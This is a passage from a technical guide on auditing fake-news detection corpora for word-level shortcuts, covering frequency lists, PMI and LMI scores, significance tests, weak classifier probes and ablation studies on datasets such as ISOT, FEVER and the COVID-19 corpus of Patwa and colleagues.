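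The lists alone don't explain why these words differ. According to *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026), a frequency list suggests what recurs, and a concordance, which shows each occurrence with the words around it, reveals how people use it. "Confirmed", for example, appears next to "cases", "tests", "number" and "total", so it more likely comes from daily bulletins of confirmed cases than from a tendency of real posts to report verified facts. Health agencies publish those bulletins, and the annotators were looking for numbers.

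The fake list also seems to reflect how the posts were collected. One example that Patwa and colleagues took from a fact-checking source describes a scene from a television series that went viral as footage of dead doctors in Italy. It reads like a fact-checker's description of a rumour, and a classifier could learn to recognise such descriptions. *Transformer based Automatic COVID-19 Fake News Detection System* (Gundapu and Mamidi, 2021) reports that "facebook post" is prominent in the fake class and not in the real one. People who spread a hoax on Facebook seldom call it a Facebook post, but fact-checkers often do. "Video" and "says" may have the same origin, though confirming this would require reading the posts.

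Another fake example is a message about hotels, restaurants and pubs in India closing until 15 October, supposedly according to the tourism minister. Its only word from the fake list is "will", which many stop lists would delete.

### Links, hashtags and other things that cleaning removes

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Text-transformers in AAAI 2021 Shared Task*, counted words in the same corpus and found "https" and "co" among the most frequent. They traced both to web addresses and suggested removing the links. Twitter shortens links to addresses that begin with "https://t.co/", which a program that separates text at punctuation splits into several "words". Neither "https" nor "co" is in the lists that Patwa and colleagues published, probably because Patwa's team had already removed links.

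Removing links makes the word lists cleaner but hides some of the strongest evidence of where posts came from. In *A Heuristic-driven Ensemble Framework for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Das, Basak and Dutta (2021) expanded the shortened links and counted how often each website and username appeared with each label in the training posts. Sky News's address (news.sky) occurs 274 times, always in real posts. The address of The Spoof, a satirical site, occurs 253 times, always in fake posts. DrTedros, the username of the WHO's director-general, occurs 110 times, always in real posts. The Guardian's address occurs only six times, five of them in fake posts, so these counts don't necessarily reflect a source's reliability.

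Das and colleagues first trained a group of transformers on posts without links or usernames, reaching an F1 of 0.9831. They then added a rule that overrides the transformers when a post's username or website had appeared with one label more than 88% of the time. This raised F1 to 0.9883, or about eleven more correct answers on 2,140 test posts. The gain is small because the remaining words already separate the classes well. But a classifier that receives the raw text can use all of these usernames and websites, and an auditor who looks only at word lists from cleaned text won't see them.

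Hashtags cause a similar problem. *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Bang, Ishii and colleagues, 2021) lists the top ten words of each class in the same corpus but counts hashtags separately from plain words. "#covid19" ranks second among real posts and tenth among fake ones, while "covid" ranks fourth among real posts and first among fake ones. Patwa and colleagues probably stripped the punctuation, so that "#COVID19" and "COVID-19" both became "covid19". Their lists then show one word shared by both classes, although the classes tend to write it differently.

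The separate forms also take up places in the top ten. "Video" is in the fake list of Patwa and colleagues but not in that of Bang and colleagues, which includes both "covid" and "#coronavirus". Similarly, "number", "reported" and "confirmed" are in the real list of Patwa and colleagues but not in that of Bang and colleagues. The posts and labels were the same, so different preparation was enough to change two or three of the ten words.

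Some teams split hashtags into words. Gundapu and Mamidi found "indiafightscorona" prominent among real posts, but their cleaning for the classifiers breaks that hashtag at its capital letters into "India", "Fights" and "Corona". An auditor who counted words after this step could easily miss the campaign slogan. Gundapu and Mamidi also used stemming, which removes endings so that "confirmed" becomes "confirm". Stemming can help a short list by merging related words such as "tests" and "testing", which take up two places in Bang and colleagues' list of top words in the real class. Lower-casing can make words ambiguous. In a second corpus that Bang and colleagues examined, the top real words include "us", which after lower-casing could be either the pronoun or the country.

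It is safest to count words twice, first in the text exactly as the classifier will receive it, including any links, and then in the cleaned text. The first count shows what the model could exploit, and the second shows what remains after cleaning. Replacing each link with the name of its website, instead of deleting it, would remove the random characters but keep the useful part.

### Why the whole corpus is a skewed baseline

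The whole-corpus list is meant to show what is normal, so that a class list can stand out against it. But the whole corpus contains both classes, and the class with more words has more influence on the list. In the COVID-19 corpus, real posts average 31.97 words and fake ones 21.65. The real class therefore has 5,600 × 31.97 ≈ 179,000 words and the fake class 5,100 × 21.65 ≈ 110,000. Real posts make up 52% of the posts but about 62% of the words. If p is a word's relative frequency, meaning its share of all the words, then

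p(whole) ≈ 0.62 × p(real) + 0.38 × p(fake)

Suppose one word occurs 90 times per 10,000 words in real posts and 10 times in fake ones, and another has the opposite pattern. The two are equally class-specific, but in the whole corpus the first occurs about 60 times per 10,000 words and the second about 40, so the first is more likely to reach the whole-corpus top ten. This probably helps explain why that list shares seven words with the real list and only five with the fake one.

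The mixture also limits how much more frequent a word can be in one class than in the whole corpus. A word that occurs only in fake posts is at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as frequent there as in the whole corpus. For a word that occurs only in real posts, the limit is 1/0.62, or about 1.6. Flagging only words that are at least twice as frequent in a class as in the whole corpus would therefore miss every word characteristic of real posts, including "cases".

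In Ax-to-Grind, the Urdu corpus, the skew is worse and goes the other way. Fake articles are 3.4 times as long as real ones and supply about 77% of the words. Haroon lists the 20 most frequent words in the whole corpus after removing stop words, and the top ones include the Urdu for "Pakistan", "Trump", "against" and "president". The list mostly reflects the vocabulary of the fake articles.

Comparing relative frequencies between the two classes avoids the problem. *Arabic Financial NLP* gives the example of a term that occurs 60 times in 30,000 words and 80 times in 80,000. The second count is higher, but the term is twice as common in the first collection, at 20 per 10,000 words compared with 10. In the COVID-19 corpus, a word that occurred 500 times in each class would look neutral by raw count, but its rate would be about 45 per 10,000 words in fake posts and 28 in real ones. Monroe and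 colleagues show that subtracting one party's counts from the other's in the Senate speeches made "the", "of" and "and" look like Republican words, because Republicans had said more on the subject.

Class size does not affect the order of words within a class list, because dividing every count by the same total leaves the ranking unchanged. The published fake and real lists are therefore valid as rankings, and only the whole-corpus list needs correcting. The simplest correction is to average the two classes' rates with equal weight. The ratio of a word's rate in either class to its corpus rate then has the same maximum of 2, which it reaches when the word appears only in that class.

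With rates for both classes, an auditor can go beyond the top k and sort the entire vocabulary by the ratio of one rate to the other. Kilgarriff points out that a word absent from one class would require dividing by zero and that very rare words crowd the top of the list, and proposes adding a constant to both rates. Suppose one word occurs 10 times per million words in the first corpus and never in the second, while another occurs 200 times per million in the first and 100 in the second. Adding 1 gives ratios of 11 and 1.99, so the rare word comes first. Adding 100 gives 1.10 and 1.50, so the more common word comes first. Scores such as pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance, refine the same comparison.

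### Counting occurrences or counting texts

A word can be frequent in a class because many texts use it or because a few texts use it constantly. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) explains that the usual statistical tests treat a corpus as if its words were drawn one at a time, although corpora are collected as whole texts. One article about a volleyball final might add 20 occurrences of "volleyball". Large differences between two groups of texts therefore arise by chance more often than the tests allow for, and the tests flag words that they shouldn't.

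Mildenberger's solution is to shuffle whole texts. For each text, a program records how often the word occurs and how long the text is. It then randomly splits the texts into two groups with the same numbers of texts as the original classes, recalculates the difference between them, and repeats this many times. If random groups often differ as much as the real classes do, the word may be class-specific only by chance. The method assumes that the texts in both groups are similar in length and type. Ax-to-Grind clearly violates that assumption, and the COVID-19 corpus does so to a lesser extent.

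A simpler safeguard is to count each text that contains a word once. But this gives a 30-word post as much influence as a 3,000-word article, a weakness that *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) notes. It also makes ordinary words look class-specific when one class has longer texts, as in Ax-to-Grind. As a compromise, Gries (2025) describes averaging a word's relative frequency across the texts in each class and comparing the averages. The choice of method can change the lists a great deal for full-length articles, but it makes little difference for tweets because few words occur more than once or twice in a tweet.

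### How overlap between the lists can mislead

Words can help a classifier even when fake and real news share many important ones. Patwa and colleagues concluded from their lists and word clouds that there is a "significant overlap" of important words between the two classes, but their support vector machine, a linear model, reached an F1 and accuracy of 93.32% on the test posts. Labelling every post real would give 52% accuracy. Logistic regression, another linear model, reached 91.96%, and two models based on decision trees reached 85.39% and 86.96%.

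As expected, the most common words in both classes name the disease, because the collectors only included posts about COVID-19. The vocabularies differ much more among less frequent words. Of the 37,503 distinct words in the corpus, only 5,141 (about 14%) occur in both classes. That figure exaggerates the difference, since many words in any corpus occur only once and so can appear in only one class. Still, the ten most frequent words are a poor guide to how much vocabulary the classes share.

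Cruz, Tan and Cheng make the same misreading of a Filipino news corpus in *Localization of Fake News Detection via Multitask Transfer Learning* (2019). They collected 1,603 fake articles from sites that Philippine journalists' organisations had flagged and 1,603 real ones from mainstream news websites. They report that the two classes share 10 of their 15 most frequent words, though their printed lists share 11. They conclude that the presence of certain words doesn't guarantee that an article is fake or real. Their best model, a version of the transformer GPT-2, still reached an accuracy of 96.28%.

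Most of the shared words are grammatical. "Si" and "kay" are markers that go before a person's name, "lang" means "only", and "daw" and "umano" mean roughly "reportedly" and "allegedly". English lists would overlap just as much, on words like "the" and "also". The words found only in the fake top 15 are "video", "Miss", "po" (a politeness particle) and "pangulong" (a form of "president").

By Cruz and colleagues' counts, 14,418 of the 27,371 distinct words in the fake articles (53%) never occur in the real ones, even though the real articles have about twice as many words in total (447,401 to 221,127). They give the proportion of words found only in fake articles as 28.62% and take this as a sign of a large overlap, but their counts show that this is a share of the combined vocabulary of both classes.

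They also list the 15 most frequent words that occur only in fake articles. They describe five as proper names and the other ten as neutral, and see this as further evidence that word choice doesn't directly indicate that an article is fake. But about half of the list comes from sport, including "torneo" (tournament), "koponan" (team), "Volleyball", "rebounds" and "MVP". The fake class seems to contain a kind of sports story that the real class lacks, so a classifier could learn to treat basketball statistics as a sign of fake news. An auditor looking for shortcuts should expect to find neutral words, since "reuters" is neutral too.

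Another result in the same paper suggests that the model had learned the writing style of each group of sites. Cruz and colleagues tested it on two texts that were neither inherently fake nor inherently real. It labelled a gossip item from a mainstream tabloid "fake" and an opinion piece from a mainstream outlet "real".

### The same labels in a second corpus

An auditor who has two corpora on the same subject can compare their lists with each other. Bang and colleagues did this for the corpus of Patwa and colleagues and a second set of tweets about COVID-19, which they call Tweets-19. In each corpus, the top tens for fake and real share four words:

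| Corpus | Only in the fake list | Only in the real list | In both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwa and colleagues | coronavirus, virus, vaccine, #coronavirus, trump, says | cases, tests, states, deaths, total, testing | covid, #covid19, people, new |
| Tweets-19 | coronavirus, fake, news, get, really, media | cases, #covid19, people, health, spread, us | covid, #coronavirus, virus, corona |

Only "coronavirus" is specific to the fake class in both corpora, and only "cases" is specific to the real class in both. "Virus" and "#coronavirus" are specific to the fake class in the first corpus and shared in the second. "People" and "#covid19" are shared in the first and specific to the real class in the second. If these words reflected truth, their classification should not vary so easily between corpora. Models that Bang and colleagues trained on the first corpus also did far worse on the second.

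However, the part of Tweets-19 that they used has only 260 tweets, 37 of them fake, which is probably why words such as "get" and "really" are in its fake list. The labels also mean something different, since annotators judged how far each tweet appeared to contain false information, whereas most of the fake posts in the first corpus came from fact-checkers. With so few tweets, the lists are better evidence that the two corpora differ than of how fake tweets about COVID-19 are usually worded.

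A word can be associated with the "fake" class in several corpora without being a sign of falsehood. "Video" is associated with it in ISOT, the COVID-19 corpus and the Filipino corpus. Verma attributes this in ISOT to the way websites publish, and fact-checkers' descriptions may account for it in the COVID-19 corpus. So an auditor still has to read the texts, even when a word is associated with the same class in several corpora.

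### What the comparison misses

Some words are too rare for a top-k list but occur in only one class. DrTedros occurs 110 times in the 6,420 training posts of the COVID-19 corpus, far too rarely to rank with "cases", but always in posts with the same label. A corpus could have hundreds of such words, and most of its texts might contain at least one.

Counting single words also misses phrases. For example, "facebook" and "post" could each be common in both classes even if "facebook post" nearly always indicated "fake". Running the same seven steps on two-word phrases would catch this, but the counts would be less reliable because phrases are rarer than words.

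Weak cues are harder to notice because no single one looks alarming. If a word is twice as common in real posts as in fake ones, seeing it once changes even odds to 2 to 1 in favor of "real". Five such words would raise the odds to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, if they occurred independently. Words in a health bulletin are far from independent, so the true odds would be lower, but a linear model can still add up many small differences that nobody would spot in a list. In Verma's test on ISOT, deleting the 100 words with the largest weights lowered F1 from 0.981 to 0.960, and deleting the top 1,000 lowered it to 0.926. Removing every suspicious word from three lists of ten would hardly have affected that classifier.

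The lists also don't prove that a particular model uses the words in them. Koloski, Stepišnik-Perdih and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of COVID-19 related Fake News via Neural Stacking*, looked for the words that vary most within each class of the COVID-19 corpus's training posts. These largely match the published lists, with "trump", "video" and "vaccine" for fake and "cases", "states" and "reported" for real. The researchers then used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its input features, on a classifier built from decision trees. The classifier's main words for "fake" included "video" and "trump", as the lists would suggest. Its main words for "real" included "cases", but also "coronavirus", the most frequent word in the fake class, and "https", "laboratories" and "invoking", none of which is in any of the top tens of Patwa and colleagues.

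## Measuring how much the words alone give away

Word lists show which words differ between the classes, but not how well a classifier could perform using those differences alone. An auditor can measure this by scoring words one at a time and then training a weak probe on many words together.

### Scoring one word at a time

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

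PMI(w, l) = log₂ [ p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l)) ] = log₂ [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Here p(l) is the share of all texts that have label l, and p(l | w) is the share among texts that contain the word w. A PMI of 0 means the word doesn't help in guessing the label. A PMI of 1 means the label is twice as common among texts with the word as in the whole corpus.

In an invented corpus of 1,000 fake and 1,000 real texts, "video" appears in 120 fake texts and 20 real ones. About 86% of the texts that contain it are fake, compared with 50% of the whole corpus, so its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "fake" is log₂(0.857/0.5) = 0.78. "Chemtrails", a conspiracy theorist's word for aircraft trails, appears in 6 fake texts and no real ones. Its PMI is log₂(1/0.5) = 1.0, the highest possible in a balanced corpus with two classes.

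PMI therefore ranks "chemtrails" above "video", although a classifier could use "video" on 140 texts and "chemtrails" on only 6. A typo that occurs once, in a fake text, also scores 1.0. Gardner and colleagues point out that a strict PMI ranking returns words that appear only once, so researchers have had to add arbitrary frequency cut-offs.

Gururangan and colleagues handled this much as Kilgarriff does, by adding a constant (100) to every count before computing PMI. "Video" then has counts of 220 and 120 and a PMI of 0.37, while "chemtrails" has counts of 106 and 100 and a PMI of 0.04. The ranking is now sensible, but the choice of 100 is arbitrary, and in a corpus this small it pushes the PMI of almost all but the common words close to zero.

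Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies the PMI by the share of the corpus that has both the word and the label:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log₂ [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

"Video" has an LMI of 120/2,000 × 0.78 = 0.047, and "chemtrails" has an LMI of 6/2,000 × 1.0 = 0.003. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used LMI on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which crowd workers altered sentences from Wikipedia and other workers judged whether the evidence supports or refutes the altered sentences. The two-word phrase with the highest LMI for "refuted" was "did not", and 83% of its occurrences in the training claims were in refuted claims.

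The eighth phrase on their list is "to be", although only 50% of its occurrences are in refuted claims. It ranks above "unable to", at 88%, because it is much more common. This ranking is reasonable as a measure of how much a phrase could help a classifier, since refuted claims make up only about a fifth of the training set and 50% is well above that. But a high LMI can come from a moderate association with a very common phrase, so the list is best read with p(l | w) beside it.

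The size of an LMI score also depends on what the auditor counts. Schuster and colleagues divided by the number of phrase occurrences in the dataset instead of the number of texts, so their top score is only about 0.0015. Scores from different datasets are comparable only when computed the same way. *FaVIQ* (2021) compares four fact-checking datasets using the same calculation. Its own claims, which derive from questions people had asked, have significantly lower scores than those in the other three datasets, including FEVER.

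Neither PMI nor LMI shows whether a difference could be chance. Gardner and colleagues test this with a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those texts that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. In the invented corpus, p₀ is 0.5, so z is 0.357/√(0.25/140) = 8.5 for "video" and 0.5/√(0.25/6) = 2.4 for "chemtrails".

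A z of 2.4 would be significant for a single word chosen in advance, but when many words are tested, some will score that high by chance. If six texts each had an even chance of being fake, all six would be fake 1 time in 64, so among 1,000 words that each occur in six texts, about 16 would turn up only in fake texts by luck. Gardner and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words tested. At a level of 0.01 and with 10,000 words, z has to exceed about 4.75. "Video" is well above this threshold and "chemtrails" is below it. When p₀ is 0.5, z for a word that occurs only in fake texts is √n, so such a word must occur in at least 23 texts to pass.

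For common words, the test has the opposite problem, because even a small imbalance can pass. At n = 10,000, a share of 52.4% is enough. This is how the test flagged "for" and "to" as artefacts in SNLI, the language inference dataset. Doubling a corpus while keeping every proportion the same multiplies z by about 1.4 and leaves PMI unchanged. So with a large z, an auditor can be more sure that a difference exists, but the difference may still be small.

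Gardner and colleagues count every occurrence of a word rather than every text that contains it. A single fake article that used "volleyball" 23 times would therefore give the word a z of 4.8, enough for it to pass the test. Mildenberger described this problem with counting words as independent draws, and counting texts avoids it. In an unbalanced corpus, p₀ should be the label's share of the texts, or the class's share of the words if the auditor counts occurrences. Fake posts contain about 38% of the words in the COVID-19 corpus of Patwa and colleagues, so setting p₀ to 0.5 there would make many ordinary words look typical of real posts.

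*CKBP v2* (2023) reports a fairly clean result for a dataset used to judge whether statements of everyday knowledge are plausible. At the same significance level, and leaving out words counted fewer than 20 times, the test flagged 83 of 3,852 words. The paper concludes that these words don't significantly affect the quality of the evaluation set, because none of them is very frequent. Low frequency only partly supports that conclusion, since many infrequent words can still predict a label together, as they do in SNLI.

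Weighted log-odds, which Monroe and colleagues recommend for political speech, also combines the strength of an association with the amount of evidence for it. It takes the ratio of a word's odds in the two classes, adding a small "prior" count so that a zero doesn't make the ratio infinite, and divides the logarithm of the ratio by its estimated standard deviation. With a prior of 0.05, the division changes the value for "chemtrails" from 4.8 to 1.1 and the value for "video" from 1.9 to 7.9.

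| Word | Fake texts | Real texts | PMI | LMI | z | Weighted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| video | 120 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.047 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| chemtrails | 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.003 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

*Distinguishing words*, a guide to the text-analysis program topica, suggests treating weighted log-odds above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant at the 95% level. That threshold suits a test of one word, but over a vocabulary of 10,000 words it would flag about 500 by chance.

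For an audit, the best approach is probably to sort by LMI, discard words whose z is below the corrected threshold, and look at p(l | w) for the rest. Once rare words are removed, the choice between measures may matter less than it seems. Zhou and colleagues computed both PMI and linear-model weights and found the two lists of top words very similar.

All of these scores are limited because they treat each word alone. In the invented corpus, knowing whether a text contains "video" removes only about 0.03 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about its label. In SNLI, the most common of the top five words for contradiction appears in just 3.2% of the contradicting sentences, yet the hypothesis-only classifier got 67% of the dataset right. To measure how much the words give away together, an auditor has to train a model on them.

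### A probe that sees only 40 words

A classifier suits an auditor, who wants to know whether someone could guess the label from the words. Monroe and colleagues reasonably object to using classifiers for a different purpose, finding partisan words. They argue that a senator's party influences word choice, not the other way round, and that nobody needs to guess the party because it is already known.

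Thibault and colleagues used a very weak classifier. For each dataset, they removed stop words, took the 40 most frequent remaining words and trained a random forest on them, with a maximum tree depth of 20 and otherwise default settings. They left out datasets that contain only tweet IDs or have a single label. The main test used only texts labelled true or false, and a second version added those labelled "mixed".

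They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the true and false classes. Their baseline guesses each label at random, in proportion to how often it occurs. If a share p of the texts is true, it gets an F1 of about p for the true class and 1 − p for the false class, so its macro F1 is about 50% however unbalanced the dataset is. That makes scores easier to compare between datasets than plain F1 or accuracy.

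They flagged 6 of the 26 claim datasets, which contain short statements, and 6 of the 8 paragraph datasets that they tested in this way:

| Dataset | Kind | Macro F1 from 40 words (%) | Random baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | claims | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| MM-COVID | claims | 77.1 | 51.2 |
| TruthSeeker2023 | claims | 66.8 | 50.0 |
| Twitter16 | claims | 66.4 | 43.3 |
| Twitter15 | claims | 62.2 | 48.9 |
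| CoAID | claims | 60.9 | 50.2 |
| BanFakeNews | paragraphs | 91.8 | about 50 |
| ISOT | paragraphs | 91.8 | about 50 |
| TI-CNN | paragraphs | 89.1 | about 50 |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | paragraphs | 72.2 | about 50 |
| Celebrity | paragraphs | 64.0 | about 50 |
| CT-FAN | paragraphs | 62.2 | about 50 |

Thibault and colleagues flag a dataset when its score far exceeds the baseline, but they set no numerical threshold. In practice, the flagged datasets were easy to separate from the rest, because the lowest flagged score is 60.9 and the highest unflagged score is 53.3, for FibVID, a dataset of COVID-19 rumours.

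The paragraph datasets probably do worse partly because a longer text contains more of the 40 words, which gives the forest more information. The two that passed are FA-KES, about the war in Syria, and FakeNewsAMT, for which crowd workers wrote the fake articles on given topics. Matching topics would explain why the most frequent words help little in FakeNewsAMT, although less frequent words could still reveal the writers' habits.

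Word counts in TruthSeeker2023 show how such a score comes about. Of the 10,664 occurrences of "Biden", 99.6% are in tweets labelled false, as are all 2,584 occurrences of "Harris". "Trump" is more balanced, with 6,229 occurrences in true tweets and 3,651 in false ones, but its 63% share in true tweets is still well above the 51% of all tweets that are labelled true. Its PMI with "true" is only 0.30, while its z is about 23. None of these words appears in most of the tweets, which may be why a forest with such strong cues still reached only 66.8%.

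In IFND, which scored highest among the claim datasets, "fact" occurs 9,384 times, all but 17 of them in false texts. Many of the false entries are probably headlines from fact-checking articles, which often begin with "fact check". By contrast, 92% of the occurrences of "court" are in true texts. A classifier could learn something from these two words about where Indian news headlines come from, but very little about which of them are false.

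FaVIQ's dataset scored 34.8%, below the baseline of 50.4%, apparently because the forest learned so little from the 40 words that it gave nearly every claim the same label. The dataset's labels are almost perfectly balanced, so a classifier that always gives the same label has an F1 of 67% for one class and 0% for the other, or 33% on average. A score this low therefore doesn't show that the words were misleading.

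### Comparing a word-counting model with a transformer

Zhou and colleagues suggest another test with a stronger probe. An auditor trains a linear bag-of-words model, looks at its most heavily weighted words, and measures how far its performance falls below that of the best available model. It is a warning sign if the words make no sense as evidence for the label and the gap is small. If the task requires understanding the text, a model that can use word order and context should do much better than one that can't.

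On FakeNewsNet, a linear model given only the titles reached about 78% accuracy, and a BERT-based model given both titles and articles reached 81%. The full article and a much larger network therefore added only about three points. The words weighted heavily toward "unreliable" were mostly celebrity names. On Fakeddit, the linear model reached 86.91%, slightly above the published 86.44% for BERT-based models.

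The Fakeddit comparison uses a previously reported figure for BERT, and a better-tuned transformer might have scored higher. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing the class balance. If a dataset had three reliable articles for every unreliable one, labelling everything reliable would reach 75% accuracy, and two models at 78% and 81% would both have learned little. A small gap between models can therefore mean that both found the same easy cue or that neither found much, and only a comparison with the majority baseline can distinguish the two cases.

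A large gap between a linear model and a transformer doesn't prove that a dataset is sound either. Zhou and colleagues balanced the classes in the 2018 edition of the NELA corpus, so guessing gets 50%. With a random split, the linear model reached 77.45% from titles, while RoBERTa reached 85.22% from titles and 96.94% from titles and articles. Part of the 19-point gap comes from the extra text. On titles alone, which is the fair comparison, the gap is about 8 points. More importantly, NELA labels every article by its publisher, and a full article contains much more of a publisher's house style than a title does. RoBERTa may have been better at recognising publishers.

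Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class. That assumption is plainly wrong for text, especially when the model counts both single words and the two-word phrases that contain them, as it did in Verma's audit of ISOT. The model still reached an F1 of 0.956, only about three and a half points behind the best linear model. Verma takes this as a sign that the task, as set up in this corpus, probably does not need sophisticated inference.

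### Taking cues away from ISOT

Ablation means removing part of the input and measuring how much the score falls. Verma ran several ablations on ISOT, where all the real articles come from Reuters and all the fake ones from other websites. Verma used logistic regression on up to 50,000 words and two-word phrases, trained and tested on a random split. The test is quick to repeat, since the whole linear study, with 20 versions of the data and model, took about twelve minutes on one processor.

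The most drastic version removed the articles themselves and left only each article's subject label. Since the two classes have no subject labels in common, the model got every held-out article right with a vocabulary of nine words. The other versions left the subject out:

| What the probe received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject label only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
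| Title and body, agency's name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, both removed | 0.9814 |
| Body only, both removed | 0.9772 |
| Title only, both removed | 0.9265 |

Duplicates matter because a random split can put copies of one article in both the training and test sets. In the uncleaned corpus, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles, or 19.4%, had an exact copy among the training articles, so the model could have memorized their labels. Verma looked only for exact copies, and counting lightly edited ones would raise that share.

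A rule that checked only for Reuters's name in brackets would be right about 99.6% of the time, and any word score would rank the name first. Yet deleting it lowers the classifier's F1 by only half a point, because the other words in a Reuters article identify the agency almost as well.

Verma also varied how the probe represents the text. Across nine versions, with vocabularies from 5,000 to 175,406 entries, F1 stayed between 0.977 and 0.984, and the smallest vocabulary scored highest. The 95% confidence interval for Verma's best linear model is almost 0.005 wide, so most of the variation between these versions could be noise. A larger vocabulary adds nothing when the first few thousand words already repeat the same information.

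Another test was to cut the amount of training data. With 135 articles, the probe had an F1 of 0.680, only a little above the 0.63 from calling every article fake. With 271 it reached 0.870, and with 543, or 2% of the training set, 0.933. The remaining 98% added less than five points. Verma argues that tasks which need real inference don't usually level off after a few hundred examples. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but levelling off early suggests a shallow signal without showing whether that signal is legitimate. Sorting sport articles from cooking articles would also take few examples, and "goalkeeper" would be a legitimate clue.

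The third was to delete the strongest words. Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights, removed the top ones together with every phrase that contained them, and trained again:

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

F1 declines slowly as words are deleted, and the decline flattens. The first ten deletions lower it by about 0.06 points per word, and the last 500 by about 0.002 points per word. If a few giveaway words were responsible for the score, F1 would drop towards 0.63 as soon as they were deleted. After 1,000 deletions, the probe still does better than it did when trained on 271 articles with the full vocabulary.

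Deleting suspicious words is a nearly hopeless way to clean a corpus like this, because the habits of Reuters reporters recur throughout their stories. Deleting "said" leaves the weekday names, and deleting those leaves hundreds of other traces of the same editorial routine. Verma writes that "The shortcut is not a token; it is a register", meaning a whole manner of writing.

House style is probably only part of the explanation. The 20 words that Verma deleted first include "said", "video", "getty" and four weekdays, which are consistent with house style. They also include "gop", "obama", "hillary", "republican" and "minister", which look more like differences in subject matter, since about half of the Reuters articles are world news and most of the fake ones seem to concern American politics. Deleting words cannot separate the two causes, because both are spread over many words. Either way,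 the classifier uses differences that have little to do with whether a report is true.

Verma also checked that a coding error hadn't caused the high scores, by shuffling the labels at random and rerunning everything. The ROC-AUC was 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This check is worth running on any surprisingly strong probe, because a bug that leaks test labels into training can produce the same high scores as a bad corpus.

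### What a probe's score can prove

If a probe given only the words of a text scores well, those words are enough to predict many of the labels. A high score for another model on a random split is therefore no evidence that it does anything more demanding. But the probe doesn't show how a larger model reaches its answers. A transformer trained on the same texts might use the same words, different shortcuts or the meaning of the text, and its overall accuracy could be the same in all three cases. Distinguishing them requires tests on the transformer itself.

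A probe's score can also depend on its earlier training. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence needed to judge them. It reached 61.7% accuracy with three labels, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label, and was only 8 points behind a strong system that used the evidence. Some of that accuracy could come from knowledge instead of a shortcut, since BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and might have learned facts that contradict a false claim about a famous actor.

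To check whether prior knowledge explained the result, they trained a smaller network on the claims twice, once starting from word representations learned on other text and once from random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones. Prior knowledge of words seems to have added about three points, and the network without it was still more than 20 points above the baseline. They conclude that knowledge is not the main reason for the result. A bag-of-words model has no outside knowledge, so it is a cleaner test.

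A weak result is harder to interpret, because a probe can only detect the kind of cue it was designed for. Thibault and colleagues warn that a dataset that passes their checks may still have other flaws. FEVER, for example, passed because their 40-word forest scored 41.3% on it, against a baseline of 50.0%. About 70% of the claims they used are labelled true, and calling every claim true would also score 41.3%, so by this measure the words give away nothing.

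Yet Schuster and colleagues found that phrases such as "did not", "yet to" and "failed to" occur mostly in refuted claims in the same dataset. When workers altered a sentence to make it false, they often just negated it. The forest probably missed this because Thibault and colleagues first removed stop words, and standard lists of those include "did", "not" and "only". It also used only single words, not phrases. Removing stop words makes a word list easier to read, but here it probably deleted the strongest clue in the dataset. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Thibault and colleagues left out claims with too little evidence to judge, while Schuster and colleagues included them.

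## Testing whether a fine-tuned transformer relies on those words

A corpus can contain a cue that a particular model ignores. Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026) reports that in MultiNLI, a language inference dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high for examples with "never" as for the rest. This odds ratio describes the data and would be the same whether or not BERT had learned to use the word. *UNMASK* also tests whether trained models rely on ten cues from MultiNLI. One of these cues had an odds ratio of about 10, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it.

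Scores on a random split can't show which cues a model uses. On ISOT, Haroon got an F1 of 1.000 from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, and the same from two linear models that only weigh words. Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicate articles before fine-tuning DistilBERT and still got 0.9993. Auditors therefore need tests that interfere with the labels, the input or the words themselves. Five kinds are in use, and this table orders them by how directly they bear on words, starting with the least direct:

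| Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| Scramble the publishers' labels | The model can recognise publishers somehow |
| Withhold part of the input | The remaining part is enough to predict many labels |
| Score each word's contribution to a prediction | Which words may have moved the model |
| Plant a wording cue and reverse it at test | A model of this kind will follow wording |
| Mask or swap the corpus's own words, with controls | This model's predictions depend on those words |

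### Scrambled publisher labels

Zhou and colleagues ran the scrambling test on the 2018 edition of the NELA corpus, where every article takes its publisher's label. They shuffled the labels among the publishers, so each site still had one label, but that label no longer had anything to do with reliability. They kept the random split, trained the same models on the shuffled labels and measured accuracy on held-out articles, where guessing gets 50%:

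| Model | Input | True labels (%) | Scrambled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | title | 77.45 | 66.29 |
| RoBERTa | title | 85.22 | 74.37 |
| RoBERTa | title and article | 96.94 | 95.04 |

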